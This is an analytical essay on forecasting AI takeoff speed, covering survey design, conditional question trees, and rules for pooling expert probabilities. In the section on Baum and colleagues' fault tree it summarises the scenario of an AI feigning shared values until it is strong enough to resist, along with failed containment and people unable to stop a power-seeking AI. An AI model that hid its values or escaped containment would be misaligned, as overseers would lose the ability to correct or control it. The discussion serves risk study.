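In 2014, Brian Tomasik collected the views of about two dozen people on takeoff speed for his website, Reducing Suffering. One of them, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, thought a "hard" takeoff in five minutes was unlikely but expected a "semi-hard" one, in which AI would take a few years to go from slightly below human level to far above it. That is a fast takeoff by the definition used so far, but researchers surveying him about a "hard takeoff" might have counted him as a sceptic. Tomasik placed Elon Musk among those who expected a hard takeoff because Musk predicted human-level AI within a few years and worried about what would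 happen next. This conflates how soon AI reaches human level with how fast it improves afterwards.

Definitions that sound exact can leave the same kind of doubt. Field and colleagues told their participants that in an intelligence explosion each AI develops a better one "faster and better than the last time, resulting in exponential growth". But if each doubling is faster than the last, growth is faster than exponential. Two participants who expect the same future could therefore disagree about whether it counts as an intelligence explosion.

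Researchers disagree about whether AI can already improve itself recursively. In an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, reported in Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26% said it already could, and 35% said it would take between three and 25 years. They had all seen the same AI systems, so much of this difference is probably about what "improve itself recursively" means.

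The starting point for measuring takeoff matters as much as the end point. AI Impacts defines HLMI as arriving only when machines can do every task more cheaply than people, including physical work. Respondents in 2023 thought it would take 17 years before AI could install the wiring in a new house. A software explosion could make AI far better than human researchers before any robot could do that, in which case the takeoff would be over before HLMI arrived. A researcher who firmly expected this might reasonably give a low probability to explosive progress in the two years *after* HLMI, and that answer would be wrongly counted as doubt about a fast takeoff.

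Estimates that seem to conflict may also be about different events. Cunningham and colleagues compare the pilot's 8–20% for a tripling of progress with a May 2026 forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. Someone could hold both views. If they thought progress could triple only after such a system existed, a 60% chance of the system and a 20% chance of the tripling would imply a one in three chance of tripling once the system existed.

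### Similar questions with different answers

AI Impacts also asks about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet in 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance of machines being able to do all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116. In the fourth survey, the dates were 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart.

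Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers to the two questions differ. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that no major disruption would interrupt science. Before answering the question about full automation, respondents had also considered four particular occupations and named one they thought would be among the last to be automated, which could have made the difficulties more vivid.

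The answers also depend on whether the survey fixes the year or the probability. Half of the respondents gave the probability of high-level machine intelligence within 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years, and the second group's implied 17 years. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

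The median respondent gave the argument for an intelligence explosion about an even chance of being broadly correct, but gave explosive progress within two years of HLMI only a 20% chance. These answers aren't strictly inconsistent, because the argument allows up to five years and claims only that the feedback loop *could* speed progress up tenfold. Respondents could accept it and still think an explosion unlikely. A forecaster who quotes the first figure as the experts' probability of an intelligence explosion is therefore probably overstating it.

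### Problems with conditional questions

Most of these surveys ask about takeoff on the assumption that HLMI exists. To compare such an answer with her own 40%, a forecaster has to multiply it by the probability that HLMI arrives. If HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, and a 10% chance, once it arrives, of being followed within two years by AI that is vastly better than humans, the probability of both is 5%.

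The assumption also covers very different scenarios. HLMI might come from language models around 2030 or from brain emulation around 2080, and a respondent may think takeoff likely in one case and unlikely in the other. The right answer averages over these scenarios, but most respondents probably answer for the one they find easiest to picture.

Other respondents have to suppose something they think is impossible. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 18% of respondents ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim", then had to imagine that some method had worked in order to answer the next questions. It isn't clear how many of them believed the statement they ticked, since only 4% of respondents said that the probability of HLMI would never reach 50%.

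Participants in METR's pilot also made forecasts assuming that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. With that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of a threefold acceleration rose from 8% to 18%, but the specialists' rose only from 20% to 20.5%. The specialists may have thought the milestone unimportant, or they may have already expected AI to reach it and so had no reason to change their forecasts. Their individual answers may also have moved in both directions without changing the median much, which is quite possible with eight people.

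Neither group thought that an AI score above human level on RE-Bench, a test of day-long research engineering tasks, would be very informative, because many of them already expected one by 2027. Most of the researchers Owen interviewed had said that AI able to solve the existing engineering tests would speed up AI research significantly. These views are compatible, because an event can have large effects without changing a forecast that already allows for it.

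### Very small probabilities

The forecaster gave biotechnology and nanotechnology 1% each, and her step-by-step estimate for one nanotechnology case was 0.6%. Müller and Bostrom's form accepted only whole percentages, starting from zero, so she would have had to round 0.6% up to 1% or down to 0%, which would have meant the case was impossible. With rounding to the nearest whole number, any estimate between 0.5% and 1.5% would have been recorded as 1%.

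A question's format can affect the answers far more than rounding does. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. The answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the question gave the odds of other rare events as examples. For scale, six orders of magnitude is the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million.

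The lower answers may be more accurate because people had something to compare their estimate with, but the examples may also have pulled the answers down. If every event on a list of examples has a probability below one in a thousand, 5% looks absurdly high by comparison, whatever the evidence about AI. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' training might protect them from part of this effect, but they haven't tested it.

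Superforecasters and specialists can give very different probabilities for extreme events. METR's pilot asked about four, including world energy consumption halving or doubling within a year. The superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5%, while the specialists' were all above 18%, at least 36 times higher. A gap remained even when both groups assumed that AI progress would accelerate threefold or tenfold.

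A forecaster can test how stable her own small probability estimates are by estimating the chance of a nanotechnology takeoff as a percentage and, on another day, in the form "1 in N". If she writes 1% and later 1 in 5,000, she doesn't really have an estimate yet, and reporting either figure alone would be misleading.

### Who answers, and what do they know?

People who think the subject is nonsense are less likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". They pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected HLMI later than those who had replied, but three answers are too few to tell us much.

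An extreme case shows how large the effect of self-selection might be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median of 5% to nearly the same question. Some of this difference comes from the answer format and the two years between the surveys, but people who go to a talk on AI risk are plainly not typical.

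Surveys of researchers could be biased in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that they may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. But AI Impacts' fourth survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences it draws on. Field and colleagues found that such researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

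It's hard to say which group deserves more trust. Company researchers told Field and colleagues that they had watched progress from the inside and seen one objection after another fail. Sceptics answered that the companies have investors to impress, and participants on the company side admitted that people who believe in rapid progress tend to join these companies. Academics said that their culture rewards criticism and that talking about an intelligence explosion can make a person look like a crank.

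Nearly all of these experts specialize in software, which matters even more for a forecast by pathway. Of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents, 107 were computer scientists, six were engineers from other fields and three were biologists or neuroscientists. AI Impacts surveys only people who publish on AI. An AI researcher can judge how much computing power her experiments need, but she has no special knowledge of how quickly a company could build a chip factory, and probably none at all of molecular manufacturing. If a future survey asked her for all four probabilities, one answer would be informed and the others would be guesses, but all would look equally precise.

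Experts also learn from the same few sources. Several of Field and colleagues' participants relied on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, and participants generally said that their colleagues shared their views. Forecasting models share methods too. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's and Epoch AI's later models of automated AI research both use a method from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra to estimate the training compute that human-level AI would need. An error in that method would affect the report and both models.

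Both Cunningham and colleagues and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise cite the pilot's 20% and 8%. The figures come from the same 18 people in both cases, so the two citations don't confirm each other.

### Choosing early questions with conditional trees

The usual way to find out whose forecasts to trust is to wait and score them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored predictions made a year ahead. A forecast of takeoff might take decades to resolve, and a question that assumes HLMI can't be scored unless HLMI arrives. If takeoff is fast, the score will come too late to be of much use.

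In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a way to get useful information sooner. They asked experts to produce "conditional trees", simplified networks of questions in which the answer to an early question changes the probability of a distant event. The study ran from May 2022 to October 2023 with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters, according to *Conditional Trees* (2024) by Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Its "ultimate question" was whether AI would reduce the human population to below 5,000 before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute later put this question on Metaculus, with the four early questions that were most informative in the study.

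A good early question resolves soon and has an uncertain answer that would change the long-range forecast a lot. For each candidate question, the forecaster gives the probability of a "yes" and her long-range forecast after a "yes" and after a "no". Her numbers are coherent only if those two forecasts, weighted by the probability of each answer, average to her current forecast.

This sketch compares a software takeoff with a hardware takeoff. It starts from the forecaster's 25% probability that software is the main cause and 10% probability that hardware is. All the other numbers are invented, and each question would resolve by the end of 2028.

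| Early question | Chance of yes | Software takeoff, if yes / if no | Hardware takeoff, if yes / if no | Typical change, software / hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the same chips, do ten times as many AI researchers make software progress at least three times as fast? | 40% | 43% / 13% | 7% / 12% | 15 / 2 points |
| Does any company build an advanced chip factory in under a year? | 10% | 34% / 24% | 37% / 7% | 3 / 9 points |
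| Does AI write at least 90% of approved code at three leading AI companies? | 95% | 26% / 6% | 10% / 10% | 4 / 0 points |

The typical change is the square root of the average squared change in the forecast. For the first question's effect on the software forecast, that is √(0.4 × 18² + 0.6 × 12²), or about 15 points. The question about factories is the best of the three for hardware even though the answer is probably "no", because a "yes" would nearly quadruple her estimate. The answer to the question about code would change her forecasts little, even if it made headlines, because she is already so sure of it.

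In a tree, each question depends on the previous answer. If extra AI researchers don't help much, her forecast is 13% for software and 12% for hardware. She would then ask about chip factories, where a "yes" would raise hardware to 39% and a "no" would lower it to 9%. If extra researchers do help, her next question would still be about software: whether algorithmic efficiency has doubled faster in each of the next two years. A "yes" might take software to 60% and a "no" to 26%.

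Early questions can also help settle disagreements. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes how people can compare views by each answering many conditional questions about the same final event. It also suggests using another person's questions with one's own probabilities, since correcting somebody else's model is easier than building one.

In METR's pilot, the gap between the median forecasts of specialists and superforecasters shrank from 12 points to 2.5 when they supposed that AI beat people at month-long projects. Learning that AI had not reached this milestone could widen the gap. If each median is treated as one person's belief, and both groups gave the milestone a 40% chance, a "no" would leave the specialists at 19.7% and the superforecasters at 1.3%, which is 18.4 points apart.

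All of these numbers come from people imagining how they would react to news, so trees have the same problems as other conditional questions. But a forecaster can check some of a tree's numbers within a few years. If she wrote that her probability of a software takeoff would rise to 43% if the experiment with extra AI researchers succeeded, she can see whether it does. If the experiment succeeds and her probability rises only to 30%, either she has since learned something else that lowered it, or the experiment mattered less to her than she said it would.

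## How should several experts' estimates be combined?

Most surveys of AI researchers report medians, but there are other ways to combine answers. Suppose n experts each give an event a probability, p₁ to pₙ, and an analyst gives the experts weights, w₁ to wₙ, which add up to 1. Four rules for combining the probabilities are common.

The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities:

pooled p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

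The geometric mean of odds works with the odds, o = p/(1 − p), so that a probability of 20% becomes odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. The rule is

pooled odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ.

To turn the result back into a probability, divide the pooled odds by one plus the pooled odds.

The logarithmic pool handles a whole list of exclusive categories at once. For each category j, raise every expert's probability to the power of that expert's weight, multiply the results, and call the product g(j). Then

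pooled p(j) = g(j) / (g(1) + g(2) + … + g(k)),

where k is the number of categories. The division makes the pooled probabilities add up to 100%. With only two categories, this rule and the geometric mean of odds give the same answer.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, or halfway between the two middle ones if there is an even number.

### Two experts, three categories

Suppose two experts with equal weight each say which technology will be the main cause of a takeoff, if there is one.

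| | Expert A | Expert B | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Geometric mean of odds, row by row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 60% | 10% | 35% | 29% | 29% |
| Hardware | 10% | 10% | 10% | 12% | 10% |
| No takeoff | 30% | 80% | 55% | 59% | 57% |
| Takeoff (software plus hardware) | 70% | 20% | 45% | 41% | 39% |

An analyst who ignores the pathways and takes the geometric mean of odds of the two totals, 70% and 20%, gets a fourth answer for takeoff, 43%. The same two experts' estimates can therefore combine to a 39%, 41%, 43% or 45% chance of takeoff, depending on the rule and on whether the analyst adds up the pathways before or after combining the estimates.

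The row-by-row method is incoherent because its three probabilities add up to 96%. The logarithmic pool is coherent, but it gives hardware 12% even though both experts gave it 10%. The experts disagree so much about the other two categories that multiplying their probabilities reduces those categories' shares, and hardware gains part of what they lose.

A difference of four points either way hardly matters when the experts are 50 points apart, but the logarithmic pool can do much worse. Suppose expert A gives 49% to software and 1% to hardware, expert B gives 1% to software and 49% to hardware, and both give 50% to "no takeoff". Both experts therefore put the chance of takeoff at 50%, but the logarithmic pool yields 22%. If each had written 0% instead of 1%, it would yield 0%.

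Under a logarithmic pool, splitting a category never raises its total probability, and lowers it whenever the experts disagree about how to divide that probability among the parts. So if takeoff is split by pathway, disagreement about how it would happen lowers the pooled probability that it happens at all. That might sometimes be reasonable, if confusion about the mechanism suggests that nobody has a good argument for takeoff, but an analyst should decide this deliberately rather than accept it as a side effect of the formula.

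### Medians can fail badly

Now suppose one expert gives software 50% and hardware 5%, a second gives software 5% and hardware 50%, and a third gives both 5%. The median for each pathway is 5%, so the medians add up to 10%. But the experts' own totals are 55%, 55% and 10%, with a median of 55%.

Two of the three experts thought takeoff more likely than not, but a reader who added up the published medians would conclude that the experts thought it unlikely. Linear pooling gives 20% for each pathway and 40% for the total, whether the reader adds the pathways before or after pooling.

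Medians are popular because one wild answer or typing mistake barely moves them. A survey can keep that advantage by computing each respondent's total and publishing the median of those totals as a separate figure. Readers can't calculate this figure unless the survey releases the individual answers.

### Agreement between parts, or consistency over time

Unlike the other rules, the linear pool always gives the same answer whether categories are merged before or after pooling. An analyst who merges software and hardware into "takeoff" gets 45% either way. In 1981, the statistician Kevin McConway showed that, with three or more categories, linear pools are the only rules that have this property and also give zero probability to anything that every expert gives zero.

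The linear pool fails a different test. Suppose an experiment shows that having ten times as many AI researchers makes software progress much faster, and both experts agree that this result is four times as likely if a takeoff is coming as if it isn't. Each expert then multiplies their odds on takeoff by four, so expert A moves from 70% to 90% and expert B from 20% to 50%.

| Order of work | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
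| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts update, then the analyst pools | 70% | 75% |
| Analyst pools, then updates the pooled probability | 77% | 75% |

The geometric mean of odds gives the same answer whether you pool the experts' estimates before or after updating them on the same evidence. So does the logarithmic pool, as long as the weights add up to 1. Christian Genest and James Zidek discuss this property, called external Bayesianity, in their 1986 review of pooling rules. A linear pool has it only if one expert gets all the weight.

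Together, the two results show that, with three or more categories, a pooling rule can pass both tests and respect unanimous zeros only if it copies one expert. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), describe the properties people want from a pooling rule as more of a wish list than a consistent set of demands. Which properties to give up depends on the purpose. Someone summarising opinion for a policymaker may need a different rule from a committee that has to act on the number.

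The 77% has a sensible interpretation, so the gap between it and 70% need not be a defect in linear pooling. Suppose the analyst thinks that one of the two experts is right and gives each an even chance of being that one. Expert A thought takeoff more likely, and so also thought the experimental result more likely, which means A should get more weight when the result occurs. If both experts put the chance of this result at 40% if a takeoff is coming and 10% if it isn't, A's weight should rise from 50% to 66%. A linear pool of the updated forecasts with the new weights gives 77%. It would be a mistake to keep the weights equal, which gives 70%.

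For a forecast by pathway, it seems more important for the pathway probabilities to add up to the total than for the method to be consistent over time. Readers will add up the pathways whatever the analyst tells them, while the analyst can go back to the experts after important news. However, Dennis Lindley argued in 1983 that the idea behind making the parts match the total is flawed, and we might indeed learn something from an expert's breakdown about how carefully they chose their total.

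### When the experts are far apart

If one expert says 1% and another says 10%, the linear pool (the plain average) gives 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. The online post *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses this example to argue for the plain average. The person in the example knows nothing about the subject and doesn't know which expert to trust.

In a more extreme example, two surveyors inspect a holiday flat. One says there is a 50% chance that it will collapse tonight, and the other says one in ten trillion. Nobody should sleep there, even though the geometric mean of the odds is only about one in three million. The second surveyor's extreme confidence should count for very little if there is a real chance that the first one noticed a cracked beam.

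The opposite case is an insider who does know something. Suppose a generalist gives a nanotechnology takeoff 10% because she has no strong view, and someone who has spent years trying to build molecular machines gives it 1 in 1,000. The linear pool is about 5%. It would still be about 5% if the specialist had said 1 in 10,000, so the specialist's stronger evidence barely changes the pool. By contrast, the geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.0% to 0.3%.

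The choice between the linear pool and the geometric mean depends on why the experts disagree. If they hold rival theories and only one can be right, the linear pool is the natural rule. If each has already weighed all the arguments and they differ because they have separate pieces of evidence, the geometric mean is easier to justify. Experts on takeoff seem to disagree for both reasons, so neither rule fully fits.

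The linear pool and the geometric mean of odds usually differ by no more than three percentage points when the probabilities are between about 10% and 90%. Outside that range, the choice between them can matter a lot. In METR's pilot, the superforecasters' and specialists' estimates for extreme events were at least as far apart as 0.5% and 18%. For those two figures, the linear pool is 9% and the geometric mean of odds is 3%.

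A single estimate of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, no matter how many other experts disagree. An expert who rounds a 0.4% chance down to zero would therefore reduce the pathway's combined probability to zero.

### What happened in forecasting tournaments?

In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues compared pooling rules on answers from about 1,300 forecasters to 69 questions about geopolitics. They rated each rule by its Brier score, the average squared gap between its probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The geometric mean of odds beat both the linear pool and the median. An earlier experiment by David Seaver, in which 11 groups of four people answered trivia questions, had found little difference between rules. However, the individual answers in that experiment stayed between 5% and 95%, a range where the rules give nearly the same results.

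A later analysis covered about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus.

| Rule | Brier score, equal weights | Brier score, more weight on recent forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Geometric mean of odds, raised to the power 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.115 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Linear pool | 0.138 | 0.122 |

The geometric mean again performs best, but favouring recent forecasts matters more than the choice of formula. A linear pool that favours recent forecasts beats a geometric mean that doesn't. For takeoff, this suggests that an analyst should focus less on the formula than on whether some of the answers predate the latest AI systems.

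One simple rule scored better still with equal weights, at 0.128. It multiplies the n forecasters' probabilities of "yes" and takes the nth root, but leaves out the step that makes "yes" and "no" add up to 100%. This is incoherent and always lowers the estimate for "yes". The rule probably did well because that offset Metaculus users' tendency to overestimate "yes", and we don't know whether experts on takeoff have the same bias.

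#### Pushing the average away from 50%

The second row of the table is an example of extremising, which raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1 to move the probability away from 50%. In Satopää and colleagues' data, this gave the best Brier scores, and the best power was somewhere between 1.2 and 3.9. In 2021, Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden derived a power of about 1.73 from a mathematical model of how experts' information overlaps. For experts A and B, extremising would lower the 43% chance of takeoff to 39% with a power of 1.73, or 34% with 2.5.

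The usual argument for this is that each expert holds only part of the evidence. Suppose everyone starts with a 20% chance of takeoff, or odds of 1 to 4. One expert finds evidence about algorithms that triples the odds, and another finds separate evidence about chips that also triples them. Each now estimates 43%, and every rule above combines the two estimates into 43%. But someone with both pieces of evidence would triple the odds twice, to 9 to 4, or 69%.

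Extremising away from 50% would make this worse, because 43% is below 50% and would move down. The estimate should instead move away from the shared starting point of 20%. In a tournament, an analyst can estimate that starting point from how often past questions resolved "yes", but there is no such record for takeoffs. If the two experts had read the same report about algorithms, 43% would already be right.

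The evidence on extremising is mixed. On Metaculus, raising the odds to the power 2.5 slightly improved the recency-weighted Brier score but did worse on a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Metaculus forecasters were underconfident before about 2020 and then improved, so extremising has less to correct. Extremising also breaks the consistency over time that made the geometric mean attractive, because it raises the effect of any new evidence to the same power.

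### Who should get more weight?

Roger Cooke's classical model, a standard method in engineering risk analysis, weights experts by testing them. Each expert gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentile estimates for questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. Over many questions, 5% of the true answers should fall below an expert's lowest value, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above the highest. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would deviate from these proportions at least as much as this expert did. The analyst multiplies this by a score that is higher for narrower ranges to get the expert's weight, and usually drops anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off.

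The method penalizes poor calibration heavily. Suppose two experts each give ranges for 20 questions. For the first expert, one true answer falls below the range, nine fall in each of the two middle parts and one falls above the range, which gives a calibration score of 1. For the second, the corresponding counts are four, six, six and four, and the score is about 0.006. If their ranges were equally narrow, the first expert would get about 170 times the weight of the second.

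Suitable test questions for takeoff would cover the inputs to the feedback loops, such as how long the next chip factory will take to build, or how much less computing a given level of AI performance will need in a year. The answers would at least identify experts who are badly overconfident about their own field. They can't show that someone who is right about construction times is also right about what happens when AI does all the research.

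Analysts could also use tests like these to give each expert a different weight for each pathway, so that software researchers count for more on software and chip engineers for more on hardware. However, the pooled probabilities may then not add up to 100%. Suppose expert A is the software specialist and gets 80% of the weight on software. The pooled probability for software is then 50%, while hardware stays at 10%. If the experts have equal weight on "no takeoff", it stays at 55%, and the total is 115%. The analyst could instead set "no takeoff" to the remaining 40%, but then the extra weight on A's software estimate raises the probability of takeoff from 45% to 60%.

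A chain of conditional questions suits specialists better. For example, software experts could estimate the chance that software alone would sustain acceleration, and chip experts could estimate the chance that adding better chips would be enough *if software alone were not*. Different people can answer each question because any answer from 0% to 100% is consistent with any answers to the others. However, the chip experts need to imagine a world in which software research has fallen short.

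Experts who share sources are a different problem. If nine people rely on one report and a tenth has independent evidence, equal weights give the report 90% of the say. When the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, averaging n of them is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. At a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of extra experts can bring this up to more than 2. An analyst who knows that several forecasts come from the same model could average those first and then count the result as one expert. Often she won't know, unless she asks people what they have read.

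### What an average hides

Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built a fault tree called ASI-PATH. It starts from a catastrophe caused by an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and works down to six conditions that must all hold:

1. A takeoff to superintelligence is possible.
2. Somebody builds an AI that can start one.
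3. Attempts to contain the AI fail.
4. People fail to give it safe goals.
5. It doesn't develop safe goals by itself.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

Further down, the tree divides the second condition into AI of a new design, brain emulation and a catch-all category. The original model had no probabilities. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) added some to compare Nick Bostrom's views with those of Ben Goertzel, who had criticised Bostrom's arguments in print.

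The two disagree about conditions 3 to 5. Bostrom thinks an AI might pretend to share human values until it was strong enough to stop. Goertzel thinks it would give itself away first, because keeping many lies consistent is hard. Bostrom thinks human values are very difficult to build into an AI, while Goertzel thinks they are only somewhat harder to learn than other things. Bostrom also expects an AI to protect whatever goals it has, while Goertzel suspects very intelligent minds may converge on similar values, perhaps ones that people would like.

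| | Bostrom | Goertzel | Baum and colleagues' weight on Bostrom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Containment fails | 0.60 | 0.50 | 10% |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.90 | 0.40 | 30% |
| The AI doesn't develop safe goals | 0.95 | 0.50 | 90% |
| Product | 51% | 10% | |

Baum and colleagues inferred these numbers from what each man had written, and they admit they put little effort into it. For convenience, they also treated the other three conditions as certain, including the two about takeoff, and they think this makes the results too high. The example is therefore useful for showing exactly where two experts disagree, but not for estimating how likely a takeoff is.

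The chance of catastrophe is 25% with the weights in the table and 26% with equal weights on every condition, even though the two sets of weights reflect different opinions. Baum and colleagues side strongly with Goertzel about whether an AI could hide its values and strongly with Bostrom about whether it would keep them, whereas someone with equal weights has no view on either question.

The average also hides disagreement about what to do. Bostrom favours strong confinement and even proposes physically isolating the scientists on a single international project. Goertzel thinks an AI is safer if it interacts with many people, because it can learn from them. In the model, confinement lowers the probability that containment fails but may raise the probability that people fail to give the AI safe goals. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that it lowers the first probability by 5 percentage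 points and raises the second by 7. The risk then falls from 51.3% to 50.7% on Bostrom's numbers and rises from 10.0% to 10.6% on Goertzel's. With equal weights, it rises from 25.9% to 26.1%. The effect is small in each case, but the pooled figure doesn't show that its direction depends on which expert is right.

This kind of disagreement seems to be common. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast and found that optimists and pessimists differed mainly over causes and predictions, and much less over moral values. The reasons people give on a podcast may not be their real ones. Still, if disputes about takeoff are similar, it would help for an analyst to publish the separate answers next to any average. Elkin and Pettigrew also discuss pooling opinions into a range, which for experts A and B would be a 20% to 70% chance of takeoff. A range is less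 convenient than the 45% average, but it shows that the experts disagree.

### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

Baum and colleagues took some answers from one expert and some from another. Alex Bates did the same with a much larger group in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay that won a third prize of $25,000 from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, in 2023. (The judges didn't endorse every argument in the winning entries.)

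Bates surveyed 42 readers of websites where people often discuss AI risk. They estimated the probability of each step in a chain leading to a catastrophe from an AI that nobody could control, assuming the earlier steps had happened. He then simulated 5,000 forecasts. For each one, he picked a respondent's answer at random, separately for each step, and multiplied the answers together. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used this method in 2018 to argue that we shouldn't be surprised to see no alien civilisations.

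More than half of the imaginary forecasts were below 3%, because one low answer is enough to make the whole product low. Bates's headline figure, 1.6%, was the geometric mean of odds of all 5,000 forecasts, but the same survey supports very different figures.

| Method | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- |
| Pool each step by geometric mean of odds, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each respondent's own answers, then use a linear pool | 17.3% |
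| Use a linear pool for each step, then multiply | 9.7% |
| Multiply each respondent's own answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Mix respondents' answers at random, multiply, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

Critics objected first to the geometric mean. Bates described the imaginary forecasts as worlds we might be living in, each with its own level of risk. If so, the overall chance of catastrophe must be the ordinary average of those risks, which was also about 9.7%. In 7.6% of the worlds the risk was above 35%, so those worlds alone add more than 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the average, which is already more than 1.6%.

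Using the geometric mean of odds can lead you to turn down a good bet. Suppose you win $80 if two coins both land heads and lose $20 otherwise. One coin is fair. The other has either a 2% or a 98% chance of heads, and you don't know which. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%, so you would gain $5 on average by taking the bet. The geometric mean of odds gives 9%, which would make the bet look like a losing one.

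Bates replied that both kinds of mean have a plausible defence, and that he cared more about the spread of risks than about any single number. The geometric mean is defensible if each of the 5,000 forecasts represents someone's opinion rather than a possible world. But most of the forecasts were not anyone's opinion, because the computer had assembled them from different people's answers.

The other main objection was that someone who is pessimistic about one step tends to be pessimistic about others, and mixing people's answers breaks this link. In the table, a linear pool gives 17.3% if it keeps each person's answers together and 9.7% if it mixes them. Bates checked the correlations between answers and judged them too weak to overturn his argument, though he accepted that mixing might have cut his estimate by about half. He also found that his estimate was sensitive to a few extreme answers.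 When he dropped the highest and lowest tenth for each step, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

Mixing would be right if the steps were unrelated and respondents' answers were correlated only because of their temperaments. That is hard to believe for takeoff, since the same doubts about the value of extra intelligence affect both the software and chip-technology loops. An analyst who surveys experts about several steps should therefore multiply each expert's own answers first and then pool the results. She can look separately at which step the experts disagree on most. In Bates's survey, self-described experts and everyone else differed clearly only on whether people could still stop a misbehaving AI once it had begun to gain power. The experts put the chance that people couldn't at about three in four, and the others put it at about one in two.
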